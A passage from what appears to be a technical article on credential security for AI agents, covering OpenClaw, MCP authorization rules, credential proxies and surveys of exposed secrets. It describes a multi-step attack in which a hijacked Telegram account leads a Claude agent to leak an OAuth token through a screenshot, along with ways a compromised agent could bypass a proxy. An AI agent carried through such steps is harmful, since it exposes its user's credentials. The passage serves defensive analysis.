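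Their tests with Anthropic's models are more relevant to ordinary users. In one, they assumed that an attacker had taken over the user's Telegram account and that the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had full access to the computer. The attacker got an OAuth token in three steps:

1. The attacker asked the agent to retrieve the token but not to show it in Telegram, because that would be insecure. The agent approved of this caution and displayed the token in a terminal window.
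2. The attacker reset the agent, which cleared the conversation from its context.
3. The attacker asked for a screenshot of the desktop. The agent sent it to Telegram with the token visible.

Each request looked harmless on its own. The agent no longer remembered displaying the token, so it could have refused the last request only if it had noticed the token in the screenshot. A sealed handle would have protected the token at the first step, though the attacker could still have told the agent to use the account.

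In another test, OpenClaw asked the user to type a password into the Telegram chat. Its current documentation describes a safer method, in which the agent names the secret it needs and the user types the value into a masked prompt. The gateway saves the value directly, so it never enters the conversation. Users have to know to wait for this prompt instead of pasting a key into the chat.

### Nine agents at a healthcare company

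Companies also leave readable credentials around their agents. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine OpenClaw agents at a healthcare technology company, which used Claude through Amazon's cloud and ran on separate virtual machines. In March 2026, a security agent with SSH access to all nine searched them for exposed credentials.

One machine's `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a shell starts, exported 12 API keys, including a GitHub token and credentials for Amazon's model service. A second machine's `.bashrc` exported another Amazon key. Two machines had OpenClaw configuration files that every user account could read. The other six machines had no findings above low severity.

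The security agent fixed all four problems the same day. It removed the keys from the shell files and restricted the configuration files to their owner. The second fix keeps other accounts out, but an agent that runs as the owner can still read the files. The security agent had also backed up the shell files before editing them, and those backups presumably still contained the keys. Files with tokens in two machines' workspaces were still unresolved when Maiti published the results.

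Maiti's longer-term solution is a credential proxy for each agent, which runs in a separate container alongside the agent's in the same Kubernetes pod. To call Claude, the agent sends a request to a local address, and the proxy adds the API key and forwards it to Anthropic. The proxy also limits the rate, destination and size of requests. Maiti doesn't describe limits on methods or paths, so a hijacked agent could presumably still do anything the key permits at an approved destination.

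Maiti writes in the summary that the company has deployed this design, but later calls it the "current migration target". The last version of the virtual machines still stored credentials in files. The results therefore cover the audit's findings and fixes and don't measure how well the proxy worked. Maiti also describes 90 days of hardening, but the dates for the three machine versions span only five weeks.

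The new design leaves some attack routes open. Containers in a Kubernetes pod share a network address, and the network rules apply to the whole pod. The rules let every type of agent reach Anthropic's API, so a hijacked agent could probably bypass the proxy and upload files there with an attacker's key, as in Rehberger's attack on Claude. The rules also let the security agent contact Google's metadata service, which can supply cloud credentials. Maiti acknowledges that this agent is the most valuable target in the fleet because it can log in to every machine.

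### What the MCP specification requires

Tool servers could make brokering routine because so many agents already use them. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), developers download MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes checking the caller's authority optional, but remote servers that do it should use OAuth. Local servers, which exchange messages with the harness through standard input and output, should take their credentials from the environment, where an agent with a shell may be able to read them.

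Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires a remote tool server to reject tokens issued for other services and forbids it to forward the harness's token to GitHub. The harness has a token for the tool server, and the tool server has a different one for GitHub. If the server follows these rules, a thief who copies the harness's token can call the tool server but can't log in to GitHub directly.

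The server also has to obtain its GitHub token without sending it through the harness. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) forbids servers to request passwords, API keys or access tokens through a form in the harness's own interface. They must use "URL mode" instead. For the support agent, it would work like this:

1. The agent calls a GitHub tool, and the server finds that it has no token for this user.
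2. The server sends the harness a web address. The harness shows the user the site's name and asks for permission to open it.
3. The user logs in to GitHub in a browser and approves the access.
4. GitHub sends the token to the tool server, which stores it under that user's identity.
5. The harness repeats the tool call, and the server uses the stored token.

The server must never send the GitHub token back to the harness. These rules make a remote tool server a full broker, although the harness's own token for the server is still a bearer credential.

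Software doesn't always follow the specification. Vercel notes that in practice, developers choose between forms and URL mode according to what the client supports, not how sensitive the data is. Apollo, which makes software for GraphQL services, lists token forwarding in its server's *Limitations*. The server forwards the harness's token because many companies' services use it to identify users and decide what they may see. But anyone who steals the token can skip the tool server and call the company's service directly.

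In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. Of these, 81 also obtained access to another service on the user's behalf, so they could act as brokers. The most common flaws, found in 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself as a client without prior approval. The researchers had chosen only servers with this feature, so the figure doesn't apply to all MCP servers. The July specification discourages the feature but keeps it for compatibility with older servers.

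### Counts of exposed secrets

The available measurements count exposed secrets and weak servers, but not how many agents use a broker. Several come from companies that sell products to address the problem they measure.

*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), by the vendor GitGuardian, reports 24,008 unique secrets in MCP configuration files. Passwork's *The state of secrets sprawl in 2026* adds that these files were on public GitHub and that GitGuardian confirmed 8.8% of the secrets as valid when it found them. That is about 2,100 working credentials.

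This is less than 0.1% of the 28.6 million new secrets that GitGuardian found in public GitHub code in 2025, but it covers only published configuration files. Most such files stay on private machines, where a scanner of public code can't reach them but an agent often can. GitGuardian partly blames MCP servers' instructions, which often recommend putting credentials directly in the configuration file. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes the same practice in official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab.

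GitGuardian also found that code changes written with Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate. The agent may not have caused the difference, because people who use it may write more programs that call outside services, and a person can paste a key into code that an agent helped to write.

A second vendor count comes from Astrix, which sells security software for agents' credentials. Astrix had a language model read the instructions for 5,205 open-source MCP servers (Skverer, 2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*). About 53% of the servers used long-lived API keys or access tokens, 8.5% used OAuth, and the model couldn't classify the credentials of another 26.4%. Of the servers with API keys, 79% took them from environment variables, though Skverer acknowledges that the model had trouble identifying how servers stored credentials. The percentages are therefore rough, and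 they reflect what the instructions recommend rather than what users did.

Astrix released a free program that fetches a server's secret from a vault and starts the server with the secret in its environment. This keeps the secret out of configuration files, but the program doesn't provide a sealed handle, because the secret is still readable in the running server's environment.

In an academic survey, Zhou and colleagues searched the internet for remote MCP servers and confirmed 7,973 live ones. Of these, 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in, 29% required a fixed token or API key, and 30.45% used OAuth. These figures cover how clients log in to remote servers. Astrix looked mainly at how open-source servers, many of them local, log in to other services, so the higher share of OAuth here doesn't show an improvement since Astrix's survey.

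Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one, which a company had meant for internal use, gave any caller access to more than 5,000 of the company's customer records. Keeping the database password on that server did not protect the records.

Smaller shares of programs leak the credentials themselves. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports token exposure in 18 of 414 internet-facing MCP servers tested in July (about 4%). *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* found problems in 520 of its 17,022 skills (about 3%). *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally* (2026) analysed the code of 10,655 MCP servers and found widespread privacy leaks, including bearer tokens and plaintext passwords. Code analysis can flag leaks in code that never runs, so it is better at finding risks than at counting actual disclosures.

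### Why readable secrets remain

Moving one token to a broker leaves the machine's other secrets in place. GitGuardian examined data from 6,943 machines infected by Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through programming packages and stole credentials. About 44% held more than ten secrets. Most of the 6,943 were shared machines for building and testing software, not personal computers. They are not a random sample, but coding agents work on both kinds of machine. GitGuardian also found at least one secret in 32.2% of companies' internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, so an agent can come across a secret just by reading the code it is supposed to change.

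Broad permissions are common partly because they spare operators from having to predict which permissions an agent will need. MCP allows a harness to start with a few OAuth scopes and request more when a server rejects a call. But each new request should also include the scopes it already has, so that earlier tasks keep working. An agent that once needed write permission may therefore keep it during tasks that only require reading. OpenClaw's proxy limits a secret by host, not by method or path, so it can't restrict what an agent does with an overly broad token on an allowed host.

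An HTTP proxy can't protect secrets for protocols it doesn't handle, such as PostgreSQL database logins, which made up about 14% of the secrets GitGuardian found in MCP configuration files. OpenClaw's proxy also can't add secrets to WebSocket messages or to requests from programs with pinned certificates.

To use a sealed handle for even a simple GitHub token, the operator has to save the token, approve a host, turn on the proxy, check that each program uses the proxy, and find and delete old copies of the token. Exporting a readable token takes one line and works immediately. The extra work matters most for a personal agent, whose user may have no security training and no one to ask when a login fails.

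Operators also hesitate to change credentials that work. According to GitGuardian, 64% of the valid secrets it found in 2022 still worked four years later, because replacing them could interrupt a running system. Moving a token to a broker carries a similar risk if the operator misconfigures it, as with the Corvic connector that put its key in the wrong part of the request. Kenney and colleagues propose testing each connector against its service's login rules. A hosted platform could run these tests once for each popular service, while operators with their own brokers would each have to run them separately.
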